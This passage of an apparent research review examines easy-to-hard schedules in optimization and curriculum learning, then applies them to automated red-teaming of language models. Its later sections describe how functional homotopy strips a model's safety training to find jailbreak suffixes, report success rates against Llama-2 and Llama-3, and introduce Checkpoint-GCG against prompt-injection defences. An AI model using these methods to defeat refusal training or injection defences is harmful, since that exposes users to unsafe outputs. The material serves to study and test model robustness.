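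Under heavy smoothing, the volume of a well matters more than its depth. Mobahi and Fisher note that, for functions that vanish quickly enough at a distance, the minimum of the heavily smoothed function lies at the original function's centre of mass. Here the wide well has eight times the area of the narrow one, which puts the centre of mass at $x=-2.33$. The bias towards wide wells grows with the number of dimensions $d$, because the multiplier that smoothing applies to a round well's depth is raised to the power $d$. In ten dimensions, smoothing at $\sigma=1$ leaves the wide well 0.025 deep and the narrow one about $10^{-10}$ deep.

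### A case where only the schedule succeeds

A schedule can also reach an optimum that direct descent would practically never find. Take a bowl covered with ripples:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[x_i^2 + 10\,(1-\cos 2\pi x_i)\right]$$

The lowest point is at zero, but every ripple has its own local minimum. If each coordinate starts at random between −5 and 5, plain descent brings it to zero about one time in ten. With 20 coordinates, all of them reach zero in about one run in $10^{20}$. Smoothing multiplies the height of the ripples by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2}$, which is less than 0.1% at $\sigma=0.6$. This leaves a convex bowl whose minimum is at zero and stays there as $\sigma$ falls. One scheduled run therefore finds an optimum that no realistic number of direct runs would find.

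Beating plain descent does not show that a schedule would beat a search that makes larger moves. A search that tried many values of one coordinate while holding the others fixed would also solve the rippled bowl easily, because the coordinates don't interact. Greedy Coordinate Gradient works rather like this, since it can replace a token with any other token in the vocabulary.

### What the theorems assume

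Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems*, identified a class of functions for which the path provably reaches the global optimum. They average over a ball of radius $\delta$ instead of using Gaussian noise, and their algorithm halves $\delta$ at each stage. The function must meet two conditions for every $\delta$:

- **Centering:** when the radius falls from $\delta$ to $\delta/2$, the minimum of the smoothed function moves by at most $\delta/2$.
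- **Local strong convexity:** within a distance of $3\delta$ from its minimum, the smoothed function curves upwards at a rate of at least some constant $c$.

In the proof, the algorithm ends each stage within $\delta/4$ of the current minimum, and the next minimum is at most $\delta/2$ away from that one. The next stage therefore starts within $3\delta/4$ of its new target. The new function is bowl-shaped out to $3\delta/2$ from that target, so the search can't get trapped. If $f$ also has a limited slope, the algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value, with high probability, after roughly $1/(c^2\varepsilon^2)$ steps. If only function values are available, not gradients, the number of steps rises to about $d^2/(c^2\varepsilon^4)$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many steps.

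The two-well function fails the centering condition. When $\delta$ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the minimum jumps from one well to the other, a distance of 6, but the condition allows only 0.1. The rippled bowl fails the convexity condition because at $\delta=0.3$ the ripples remain within the required distance. Its path reaches the optimum anyway, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Hazan and colleagues left open whether a more lenient property would better describe the method's power.

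The theorem also implies that every run ends at the same minimum, wherever it starts. This is because the first smoothing radius is half the width of the search region, which makes the first smoothed function convex over the whole region. The theorem therefore guarantees the quality of one solution and rules out finding different ones.

Mobahi and Fisher (2015), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimization by Gaussian Continuation*, proved a weaker result for a broader class of functions. If $\hat{x}$ is the point where the path ends, then

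$$f(\hat{x}) \le w_1 f^\dagger + w_2\sqrt{\alpha}$$

where $f^\dagger$ is the minimum of the simplified function and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are positive numbers that do not depend on $f$. The quantity $\alpha$, which they call the optimization complexity, measures how much fine detail $f$ contains, with the finest detail counting most. A smaller $\alpha$ guarantees a lower final value.

The proof uses the fact that Gaussian smoothing spreads a function out the way heat spreads through a material. The gradient is zero at every point on the path, so moving the point slightly hardly changes the value. The value changes only because $\sigma$ changes, at a rate that depends on the curvature. A function with little fine detail can't curve downwards sharply, which limits how far the value can rise as $\sigma$ falls.

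Researchers can calculate $\alpha$ for some kinds of function without running the search. But the bound assumes that a continuous path exists, which is not true of every function. Hazan and colleagues add that the bound guarantees only a fixed level of precision and assumes the smoothed functions can be computed and minimized. The bound also limits the final value without identifying the solution. On the two-well function, the path ends at −0.8, close to the best value of −1 but in the wrong well.

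Hazan and colleagues tested their algorithm on a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. Ordinary training stalled in a narrow valley of the loss, which enough smoothing removed. The graduated algorithm reached a much better solution than ordinary training. The test covered only one small network and doesn't show whether restarting ordinary training from other points would have done as well.

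### Where the guarantees stand now

Later work has avoided some of these assumptions. *Global Optimization with A Power-Transformed Objective and Gaussian Smoothing* (Xu, 2024) addresses the shift in the optimum that smoothing causes, as in the two-well function. To maximize a function $f$, Xu smooths $e^{Nf}$ instead of $f$, which makes the highest peak dominate when $N$ is large. For any fixed $\sigma$ and a large enough $N$, every peak of the smoothed function lies close to the global optimum, so the method needs no schedule.

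The guarantee is about an average that the program must estimate from samples. When the search is in the wide well at $x=-3$ and $\sigma=1$, only about one sample in a billion lands within 0.1 of the centre of the narrow well, so a program with a normal budget would not detect that better well. *Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization* (2026) reduces the noise in such estimates, which improves the constant in the running time but not the rate.

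GNC itself still has no general guarantee. *Advances in Global Solvers for 3D Vision* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for tasks such as working out a camera's position from matched points when some of the matches are wrong. GNC begins by treating all measurements alike, then gradually reduces the weight of those that fit badly. According to the survey, it often gets close to the global optimum and works reliably when 30–50% of the measurements are wrong. It may fail when more than half are wrong, when the wrong ones cluster near the correct ones, or when the schedule moves too fast.

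The survey also compares GNC with methods that prove their answers optimal. Branch-and-bound, which divides up the whole search space and discards regions that can't contain the optimum, typically handles fewer than 20 measurements. GNC handles more than 1,000 but can't certify its answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest using GNC to find a solution and a slower method to certify it. Red-teamers have no practical equivalent of that certifying method for a large language model.

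If direct search already finds the optimum, an easy-to-hard schedule adds computation without improving the result. *Curvature Residual Geometry in Bregman Regression* (2026) compared direct optimization with warm-started continuation in 200 trials on synthetic data. Among the runs that converged, the two methods reached nearly identical values, but continuation took three to four times as many iterations because it had to solve the intermediate problems. On two real datasets, it took four to five times as many.

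### Moving a population through the levels

Graduated non-convexity (GNC) tracks one point, so each run can end in only one local minimum. Other methods move a population of points from easy levels to hard ones, and different points can settle in different minima.

Simulated annealing moves a single point at random. It always accepts a move that lowers the cost, and it accepts a move that raises the cost by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ starts high and slowly falls. Blake and Zisserman note that this eventually finds the global minimum but may take a very large amount of computation. The standard schedule sets $T = C/\log(1+k)$ at step $k$, for a constant $C$. Cooling to $C/10$ takes about 22,000 steps, and cooling to $C/20$ takes about 485 million.

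**Annealed sampling** applies the same idea to a population of points. The goal at each temperature $T$ is to spread the points with a density proportional to $e^{-f(x)/T}$. When the temperature falls, the program copies points that have become more probable, drops some of the others, and moves all the points at random to spread out the copies. For the two-well function between −6 and 6, the narrow well and its surroundings should hold about 30% of the points at very high temperatures, 20% at $T=0.25$, 40% at $T=0.1$ and 83% at $T=0.05$. A large population therefore keeps points in both wells over a wide range of temperatures.

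**Multilevel splitting**, which statisticians developed to estimate the probability of rare events, uses thresholds instead of temperatures. It starts with random points, keeps those with a cost below an easy threshold, and replaces the rest with copies of the survivors. It moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that goes back above the threshold, and then lowers the threshold. This suits red-teaming, where a prompt only has to be bad enough to count as a failure. With a final threshold of −0.7, both wells count as failures, and a population that covers both can report both.

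These methods still lose wells. A population can't keep a well that none of its points has found, and 100 points can't hold more than 100 wells. Early levels may also favour the wrong places. Below a threshold of −0.4, the narrow well makes up only 10% of the remaining region. If 20 survivors are spread evenly over that region, there is an 11% chance that none is in the narrow well. With 100 survivors, the chance is about one in 50,000. Only the narrow well goes below −0.8, so a population that loses it gets stuck at that level.

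Repeated copying removes variety even when all the wells are equally good. Suppose each round draws a new population of $N$ points at random from the old one, and no point crosses between wells. On average, the chance that two randomly chosen points are in different wells is multiplied by $1-1/N$ each round. With 100 points, 37% of the original chance remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. Copying less often slows the loss. Random moves can return points to an empty well only if they are large enough to cross the barrier.

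Cooling too far also drops wells from the sample, because annealed sampling is designed to concentrate on the single best solution as the temperature falls. At $T=0.02$, it should put more than 99.9% of the points in the narrow well. A developer who wants several kinds of failure has to stop earlier or save the failures found along the way.

### From real numbers to tokens

Because tokens are discrete, a search over prompts needs a substitute for the Gaussian blur, such as averaging the loss over random edits. Suppose each token of a 20-token suffix stays in place with probability $\rho$ and is otherwise swapped for a random token. If a failure depends on all 20 tokens, it survives the edits with probability $\rho^{20}$, which is 12% at $\rho=0.9$ and about one in a million at $\rho=0.5$. If it depends on only five, the chances are 59% and 3%. A schedule that smooths this way would favour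 prompts that still work after edits, just as Gaussian smoothing favours wide wells, and could make failures that depend on exact wording harder to find.

The best prompt also changes in jumps. As the loss gradually changes, one prompt remains the best until another overtakes it, and the new one may differ in every token. For functions of real variables, Mobahi and Fisher give a condition on the second derivatives that guarantees a continuous path, but a function of tokens has no second derivatives. A discrete version of Hazan and colleagues' conditions would require each new best prompt to be within a few edits of the last one, with no local optima in between where the search could get stuck.

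Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Homotopy*, avoid part of the problem by changing the target model's weights, which are continuous, while the prompt stays discrete. They argue that a small change to the weights should leave mostly the same prompts working. This is a plausible assumption about the model, not a theorem.

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues prove that finding an input, such as a prompt, that minimizes a model's loss is NP-hard if nothing is assumed about the model. An efficient algorithm for every case of an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems with no known efficient algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

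The proof uses 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about true-or-false variables. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Wang and colleagues turn any such formula into a small neural network:

1. Each variable becomes an input that is 0 or 1.
2. For each clause, the network adds up the three terms, counting "not C" as 1 minus C, and caps the sum at 1. The result is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.
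3. The output is minus the sum of these results.

With $k$ clauses, the output can reach $-k$ only if all the clauses can be true together. A method that could always find the best input to a network could therefore solve any 3SAT problem. Wang and colleagues extend the result to language models by arguing that a language model with no restrictions on its structure could contain such a network.

The theorem applies to the worst case, and its proof uses networks that encode logic puzzles rather than networks trained on text. Even 3SAT is often easy in practice. Random formulas with few clauses per variable usually have solutions that are quick to find, and random values make seven in eight clauses true on average. NP-hardness describes how the work grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to find a 20-token suffix for one particular model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient's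 success against Llama 2 shows that direct search can solve many real cases.

The result doesn't favour either schedules or direct search. If no efficient algorithm solves every case, no efficient schedule does either. A schedule can still do better on the cases that occur in practice, provided trained models have some regularity it can use. For example, failures on a weakened model might lie a few edits away from failures on the original.

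## Experiments on curricula in model training

Easy-to-hard schedules have been tested far more often in neural network training than in red-teaming. Training is also a search, in this case for network weights that give few errors, and the schedule usually orders the training examples. As in red-teaming, an easy-to-hard schedule may reach the usual result sooner, or it may reach a result that unordered training would miss.

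### The original claim

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, treated a curriculum as a continuation method that simplifies the training data instead of blurring the objective. If $P(z)$ is the final distribution of training examples, stage $\lambda$ of the curriculum draws example $z$ with probability

$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z)$$

Each example $z$ has a weight $W_\lambda(z)$ between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first the weights favour easy examples. As $\lambda$ rises, no weight falls and the mix of examples becomes steadily more varied. At $\lambda=1$ every weight is 1, so the last stage is ordinary training. Bengio and colleagues predicted that a curriculum would speed up training and, where there are many local minima, lead to better ones.

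One experiment tested learning speed on a perceptron, a simple classifier whose training objective has no inferior local minima to get stuck in. After 200 training examples, perceptrons that started with the easiest examples made fewer errors on average than those trained in random order, over 500 repetitions.

The evidence for better minima comes from a network with three hidden layers that sorted images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Bengio and colleagues trained it first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the full range of shapes, for up to 256 passes through the data. They tried several switching points with 20 random seeds each. The network made the fewest errors when the easy shapes took up half the training time. A network trained on both sets of images together did worse, so the extra examples don't explain the gain.

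Both kinds of network had stopped improving, which suggested to Bengio and colleagues that the two kinds had reached different local minima. But they inferred this from error rates, not by comparing the networks themselves. Training also stopped when the error on held-out images was lowest, which can happen before the weights reach a minimum of the training objective.

A third experiment trained a model to rank possible next words, first on text that contained only the 5,000 most common words and finally on text with the 20,000 most common. When training stopped, the average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it, or roughly rank 16 instead of rank 17. The gap was still growing, so the experiment doesn't show what either model would have reached with more training.

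### A test with 25,000 networks

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to measure how much the order of examples contributes to a curriculum's effect. A curriculum puts easy examples first, but it also starts with a small training set. To separate these effects, they included a control in which the training set grew at the same pace but examples joined it in random order. They also tested the reverse order, with the hardest examples first.

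The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. It tested 540 schedules, which combined 180 rules for how fast the training set grows with the three orders, and ran each schedule three times. The best of so many schedules will look good partly by luck, so for a fair comparison the experiment also included 540 networks trained in the ordinary way, divided into 180 groups of three. Many schedules beat the average ordinary network, but none was significantly better than the best of these groups.

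The order of training examples made no visible difference to final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best average result came from a random-order schedule. But networks trained on the hardest images first did learn those images earlier.

Easy-first schedules helped when Wu and colleagues cut training short. They gave no advantage at 17,600 steps, some at 1,760, and more at 352, which is a single pass through the data. At 352 steps, random-order schedules also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from starting with a small training set. This pattern fits the "faster" hypothesis.

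Easy-first schedules also helped, by a large margin, when 20% to 80% of the labels were wrong. But at 20% and 60% noise, the best schedules never used the mislabelled images. That benefit comes from leaving out bad data, which a developer could do without ordering the examples. The findings for ordinary, short and noisy training also held on larger collections of food photographs. All of these experiments tested image classification with difficulty scores fixed before training, and Wu and colleagues warn against extending the findings to very different tasks.

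*On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* is more favourable to curricula, reporting faster learning and better final accuracy on some of the same image datasets. It also proves that, under mild conditions, an ideal curriculum changes the shape of the training objective but not the position of its global minimum. Any lasting difference therefore has to come from where the search gets stuck.

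### Functions that ordinary training can't learn

Mathematicians have proved that a curriculum makes a very large difference in learning one family of functions, called $k$-parities. A $k$-parity takes $d$ inputs, each +1 or −1, and outputs the product of $k$ of them. The learner gets examples of inputs and outputs and has to work out which $k$ inputs are multiplied.

If +1 and −1 are equally common, a guess that includes 19 of the 20 correct inputs predicts the output no better than a guess that includes none. There are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 inputs from 100.

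The problem is much easier when most inputs are +1. If only one input is −1, the output shows at once whether that input counts. More generally, if each input has average value $\mu$, its covariance with the output is

$$\mu^{k-1}(1-\mu^2)$$

when the input counts, and zero when it doesn't. For $k=20$ and inputs that are +1 in 97.5% of cases, $\mu$ is 0.95 and the covariance is about 0.037, so a few thousand examples are enough to identify the 20 inputs. With evenly mixed inputs, $\mu$ is 0 and the covariance disappears.

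Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, turned this into a two-stage schedule, with mostly +1 inputs followed by evenly mixed ones. In one experiment, a network trained this way learned a 20-parity on 100 inputs in 16,000 passes, while a network trained only on mixed inputs still did no better than guessing after 25,000. During the easy stage, the scheduled network also did no better than guessing on mixed inputs, but its error fell quickly to zero after the switch. An easy stage may therefore have taught a network something useful even if the network still fails on the hard problem.

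The unscheduled network in this comparison never received the easy inputs, so the two networks differed in their data as well as in its order. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) removed the difference in data in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*. Both of their networks are trained on the same data, in which a small fraction $\rho$ of the examples is easy, and the scheduled network gets the easy examples first.

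| | What it counts | With the curriculum | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornacchia and Mossel | computations | about $d^3k^8$ | $d$ to a power that grows in proportion to $k$ |
| Abbe and colleagues | training steps | about $d$ | at least about $d^2$ |

Both rows leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The figures without a curriculum apply to gradient training with limited precision, and the second row assumes that $k$ is at least 6 and $\rho$ is below about $1/d^4$. In the first row, the gap grows without limit as $k$ increases, so for large $k$ ordinary training fails with any realistic amount of computation. In the second row, where only the order differs, the guaranteed speed-up is a factor of about $d$. This excludes the time needed to find the easy examples, which increases as they become rarer, although in the experiments a program sorted ten million examples in under a second.

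The curriculum's advantage disappears when easy examples are common. In Abbe and colleagues' experiments with a 5-parity, the network trained with a curriculum needed about the same number of steps for every value of $\rho$, the share of easy examples, while the network trained without one needed fewer steps as $\rho$ rose. At $\rho = 0.5$, training went worse with the curriculum than without it.

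Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can also learn a parity without a curriculum, finding the right inputs quickly from about $d$ examples. As with the rippled bowl, the schedule helps one kind of search solve a problem that another kind solves directly.

Both groups also found functions for which the easy stage helps little. Abbe and colleagues tested a sum of two parities, one on five inputs and one on six others. The curriculum helped only with the five-input part. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed functions, called Hamming mixtures, that follow one parity when few inputs are +1 and an unrelated parity when many are. A model whose schedule starts at one end learns the first parity and then has to start again on the second. They proved that every schedule with a fixed number of stages fails on some function of this kind, and conjectured that a gradual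 shift through all the levels would succeed.

### Solutions that arrive from other tasks

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a search that doesn't follow a single path from easy to hard. Its task is to steer a simulated two-legged walker across obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. POET keeps up to 20 courses at a time, each paired with a neural network that controls the walker, and repeats three operations:

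1. Create new courses by randomly altering existing ones, and keep those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current controllers.
2. Train each controller on its own course.
3. Try the controllers on one another's courses, and replace a course's controller if another one does better.

Direct training failed on the difficult courses that POET had solved. On each of five courses, five runs from scratch reached best scores between 13.6 and 39.6, far below the 230 that counted as a solution. The walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle because they lost 100 points for falling over. Stopping is a local optimum, since a walker that starts trying to jump will usually fall before it learns to land.

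Five failures on one course would be weak evidence, but none of the 25 runs came close to the threshold.

The comparison with an ordinary curriculum is more relevant to schedules. In that comparison, a controller started on flat ground, and the obstacles grew step by step towards those of the target course. It often solved the easiest group of target courses but failed to match POET on the two harder groups. Both methods had the same number of training steps, but POET's count included only the line of courses and transfers that led to the solution. It excluded the branches that did not contribute to it, although nobody could have known in advance which ones to skip. The targets were also courses that POET had already solved, which gave POET a further advantage.

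A third control avoids both problems. When POET ran without transfers, it solved none of the courses in the most difficult group.

One of these transfers went from a harder course to an easier one, which an easy-to-hard schedule would never do. A controller on flat ground had learned to move along on its knees, and 3,000 more rounds of training didn't change this. A copy trained on a course with small stumps kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the standing controller back to flat ground, where it went on to score 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling one.

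### Recent studies of language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare ordered training with training that mixes easy and hard examples from the start. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained open models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic problems and logic puzzles. They tested easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules with the same number of updates and found no consistent advantage for any schedule. For example, one small model solved 3% of the longest arithmetic chains before training. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27% with random order and 28% with an easy-to-hard schedule. They didn't measure how quickly the models improved, so a difference in speed remains possible.

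Order also had limited effects in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same sequence of learning phases. Smaller models trained more stably with a curriculum, but the difference was smaller in larger models.

*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) did find that ordering the data helped in pretraining. The researchers took the examples that an ordered run had used up to its best point, shuffled them and trained a new model on them. The new model did better than one trained on a random sample of all the data, but worse than the ordered one. This separates the effect of order from the effect of data choice, as Wu and colleagues' random-order control did. However, the comparison favours the ordered model, because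 the researchers chose the stopping point where that model did best.

The results for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks are also mixed:

- *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used the same kind of logic puzzle as Mordig and colleagues. Average accuracy was 31.0% before training, 41.2% with random mixing and 44.8% with a curriculum.
- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) shifted gradually from easy to hard problems. Compared with balanced sampling, it reports gains mostly on hard and unfamiliar problems.
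- *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that easy-to-hard training favoured hard problems and hard-to-easy training favoured easy ones. Neither matched uniform mixing overall.

The last of these results shows a difference in the final model, not just in the learning curve. Forgetting is a likely reason, because each schedule favoured the problems that came last. Repeating some old examples helped most on the earlier or easier problems, which fits this explanation. Forgetting could also explain the gains on hard problems in the 2025 study, but not Mordig and colleagues' results, which showed no such gain.

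Order may also affect how reliable training is. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) trained a language model to design neural networks. Random order matched or beat the curriculum's best score in most comparisons, but its results varied more from one pass to the next. After one pass, none of the 15 designs from the model trained in random order worked.

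In all these comparisons, the unordered run included easy examples. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied training without them. They asked a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never found the path by chance, so it never earned a reward. Four training methods failed, including three designed for scarce rewards. Adding an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes each, solved the problem without any change to the training method.

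Some kinds of easy graphs did not help. Trained on two-branch graphs, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. Trained on graphs whose branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer and never practised turning back from a dead end. Training on a mixture of all the sizes worked again, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance which easy problems are useful.

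Prakash and Buvanesh gave the model easy and hard graphs together, in no set order. It learned the easy ones first because only those earned rewards. Including suitable easy problems was therefore enough, without a planned sequence.

### When order matters, and whether red-teaming qualifies

Schedules make the largest difference when the hard problem gives no learning signal. This was true of the star graphs and, in effect, of parities with evenly mixed inputs. It is also true of attackers trained against a robust target model, as in the cold-start problem that Yin and colleagues describe.

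Greedy Coordinate Gradient, by contrast, always has a signal, because its loss changes with every token swap even if the target model refuses every time. It can still get stuck, like the walkers that were rewarded for moving forward but stopped at the first gap. Results on missing rewards therefore have little bearing on this kind of search, and POET is the closer comparison.

Red-teaming budgets are usually tight because every attempt requires at least one run of the target model and developers have limited time before a release. But the gains Wu and colleagues found from curricula on short budgets disappeared with longer training. If attackers behave the same way, a schedule that does better on a small budget has only found the same failures sooner. It is unknown how long a red-teaming run has to be before such gains disappear.

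In automated red-teaming, judges that mistake harmless replies for failures are the counterpart of noisy labels. Starting with clear-cut cases might help an attacker when the judge makes such mistakes, but checking the judge's decisions would address the same problem without a schedule.

The hardest condition to check is whether the solution to the easy problem is part of the solution to the hard one. The inputs that matter in an easy parity also matter in the hard version, and walking upright is useful on almost any course. But with a Hamming mixture, the model learns the wrong parity in the easy stage. A weakened target model could resemble either case. It may have the same weaknesses as the original but more exposed, or it may fail for reasons that don't exist in the original, in which case the attacker learns tricks that don't work on the original. The experiments on model training can't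 settle which is more common.

The star-graph results also suggest a control for red-teaming experiments. One attacker could train on a mix of weak and strong target models, and another could train on the weak models before the strong ones, with the same total budget. If both attackers find the same failures, the weak models are useful, but training on them first doesn't help.

### One network or many failures

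Training produces one network, which most of these studies judge by a single number, whereas the goal of red-teaming is to find a set of failures. A schedule that leads every run to the same excellent solution is ideal for training, but it would be a poor way to find the range of a model's weaknesses.

Models trained on different schedules can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Two classifiers that are each right on 90 of 100 images may share all ten errors or none. Likewise, two attackers that each succeed on 40% of requests may succeed on different ones. Wu and colleagues' results show that changing the order of examples rarely improves accuracy in ordinary training, but not whether the final networks make the same mistakes.

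POET is an exception, because it produces a collection of courses and controllers. To measure the collection's coverage, the researchers drew 3,000 difficult courses at random and calculated the distance from each to the nearest course POET had solved. The solved courses covered significantly more of the space with transfers than without them. This measure is like counting the requests for which a red-teaming attacker has found at least one working prompt. It doesn't show whether POET found several different solutions to the same course.

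## Prompt search that starts on a weakened target model

A search for prompts that cause failures can start on a weakened copy of the target model, where they are easier to find, and then move in steps to the original. Two studies tested this with searches that edit a suffix token by token, one against models trained to refuse harmful requests and the other against models trained to ignore prompt injections. In both, the schedule greatly raised the success rate.

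### Functional homotopy

Wang and colleagues build their schedule by undoing a model's safety training. An ordinary search keeps the model fixed and edits the suffix. Functional homotopy starts the other way round:

1. Keep an arbitrary suffix fixed and fine-tune the original model $\theta_0$ until it complies. Save the versions $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots, \theta_t$ that appear along the way, each less safe than the last.
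2. Search for a suffix that works on the weakest version, $\theta_t$.
3. Use that suffix to start a search on $\theta_{t-1}$, which is nearly the same model, and continue in this way back to $\theta_0$.

Wang and colleagues took two shortcuts in their experiments. They fine-tuned each model once for all the test requests, which took about 20 minutes, or a few seconds per request. They also skipped most of the saved versions. With 500 versions, the search first attacks number 250. If it succeeds, it takes the suffix to number 125, which is closer to the original. If it fails, it discards the suffix and tries number 375, which is weaker.

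Models weakened by training them only to produce the agreeable opening often produced nothing else, and the judge did not count that as a failure. Fine-tuning on 8,000 red-teaming examples reduced this problem.

### Success after 1,000 iterations

Wang and colleagues tested 200 harmful requests and used another language model to judge the replies. They added the schedule to three kinds of search. The first tries random token swaps and keeps the best. The second, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist swaps. The third, AutoDAN, evolves whole readable prompts from a set of handwritten ones.

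| Search method | Llama-2, direct | Llama-2, with schedule | Llama-3, direct | Llama-3, with schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random swaps | 37.5% | 99.5% | 47.0% | 76.5% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 99.0% | 59.0% | 77.5% |
| AutoDAN | 61.5% | 68.5% | 19.5% | 14.5% |

With the schedule, random swaps succeeded on 124 more of the 200 requests on Llama-2, far too many to be chance. AutoDAN succeeded on ten fewer requests on Llama-3, which could be chance. Even so, the schedule clearly helped AutoDAN much less than it helped the token searches. This may be because AutoDAN works from a small set of handwritten prompts. If most of these already work on a weakened model, the easy stages produce nothing the search can use later.

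On two weaker models, Mistral and Vicuna, every direct search already succeeded on at least 98% of requests, so the schedule could barely improve the success rate.

Stopping at 1,000 iterations doesn't show whether the schedule finds different failures or the same ones faster, because the direct searches were still improving. Between 500 and 1,000 iterations, direct random search rose from 28.0% to 37.5% on Llama-2 and from 33.5% to 47.0% on Llama-3. If each further doubling of iterations added as many points, direct search would match the schedule's result after about 4,500 iterations on Llama-3 and about 92,000 on Llama-2. These rough extrapolations from two measurements suggest a moderate speed-up on Llama-3 and a very large one on Llama-2. Running 4,500 iterations is quite feasible, since an earlier attack that Wang and colleagues cite allowed up to 10,000 random iterations.

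The budgets weren't fully matched either. When the search fails on an intermediate version and moves to a weaker one, Wang and colleagues don't count the iterations spent on the failed attempt. A scheduled run listed at 1,000 iterations may therefore have used more. The comparison with GCG is biased in the opposite direction, because computing gradients makes each GCG iteration take 85% longer than a random one.

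### The claim about local optima

Wang and colleagues say that their method avoids local optima, and they support this with plots of the loss during the search. They measured the loss on the original model of suffixes that the schedule found on weaker models, and compared it with GCG's loss at the same iteration. The schedule's loss falls steadily to a low value, while GCG's levels off at a higher one.

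However, the plots cover only requests on which GCG failed and the schedule succeeded. Any two random searches compared this way would produce a similar picture. Suppose an experimenter runs GCG twice with different seeds and keeps only the requests on which the first run failed and the second succeeded. The first run's average loss will end high and the second's low, although both use the same algorithm.

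The same selection affects a test of how far the model has to be weakened. For each model, Wang and colleagues chose 25 of these hard requests on which the schedule that began at the most weakened version had already succeeded. Schedules that began closer to the original succeeded on 13 of the 25 for Llama-2 and 6 of the 25 for Llama-3. Starting closer to the original may explain part of the drop, but a second run of the full schedule might also have failed on some of the 25.

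An experimenter could check whether GCG had reached a local optimum by testing every possible one-token change to the suffix. For a 20-token suffix on Llama-2, there are about 640,000 such changes, and testing them takes as many model runs as 1,250 steps of GCG. Restarting GCG from other suffixes would then show whether the optimum is hard to avoid or the first start was unlucky.

Other evidence also suggests that the starting point matters a great deal, because token searches have poor guidance. Wang and colleagues ranked every possible replacement for a token by its gradient and by its true loss. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the two rankings scored between 0.503 and 0.517, compared with about 0.50 for a random ranking. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 50 prompt injections, and GCG's gradient shortlists led to no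 lower loss, on average, than random shortlists of the same size. Which did better in a single run depended largely on the starting suffix and other random choices. However, GCG clearly beat random swaps in the direct searches on Llama-2 and Llama-3.

### Solutions that the path can miss

Functional homotopy would be safest if the sets of working suffixes were nested, so that every suffix that works on the original model also works on all the weaker versions. A search could then start with a large set of solutions and narrow it without losing any that work on the original model. Wang and colleagues' diagram of the method shows this kind of shrinking set.

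Their own data contradict it for the two robust models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. They took suffixes that had worked on the original model for 50 requests and tried them on the weakened versions. Most still worked on Vicuna, but they often failed on Llama-2 and Llama-3, even though the weakened versions were less safe. Fine-tuning evidently changes more than a model's willingness to refuse, and a suffix tuned to one set of weights can stop working on another.

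The original model therefore has failures that the weakened versions lack. The schedule can still find such a failure if edits in the last few stages happen to reach it, but the early stages don't help and may lead the search away from it. This is the discrete counterpart of the narrow well that disappears under heavy smoothing.

On Llama-2, the missing solutions hardly affected the success rate, because the schedule found a working suffix for 199 of the 200 requests. On Llama-3, it failed on 47 requests, while direct GCG succeeded on 118. Direct GCG may have succeeded on some of those 47, in which case the schedule misses some of the target model's failures as well as finding new ones. Wang and colleagues report only the totals, not which requests each method solved, so their results don't show whether this happened.

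### Checkpoints from a defence's own training

Training programs save checkpoints, so a developer who trains a model to resist attacks already has a series of weaker versions of it. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025, revised October 2026) uses these checkpoints to test a defence before release. Its method, Checkpoint-GCG, attacks the undefended model first and then the checkpoints in training order, starting each new search from the suffix found in the previous one.

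They tested two defences against prompt injection. StruQ uses special delimiters to separate the user's instruction from outside data and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data. SecAlign trains the model to prefer an answer to the user's request over an answer to the injected one. In the main test, the injected instruction is to print a certain word, and the attack succeeds if the reply begins with that word.

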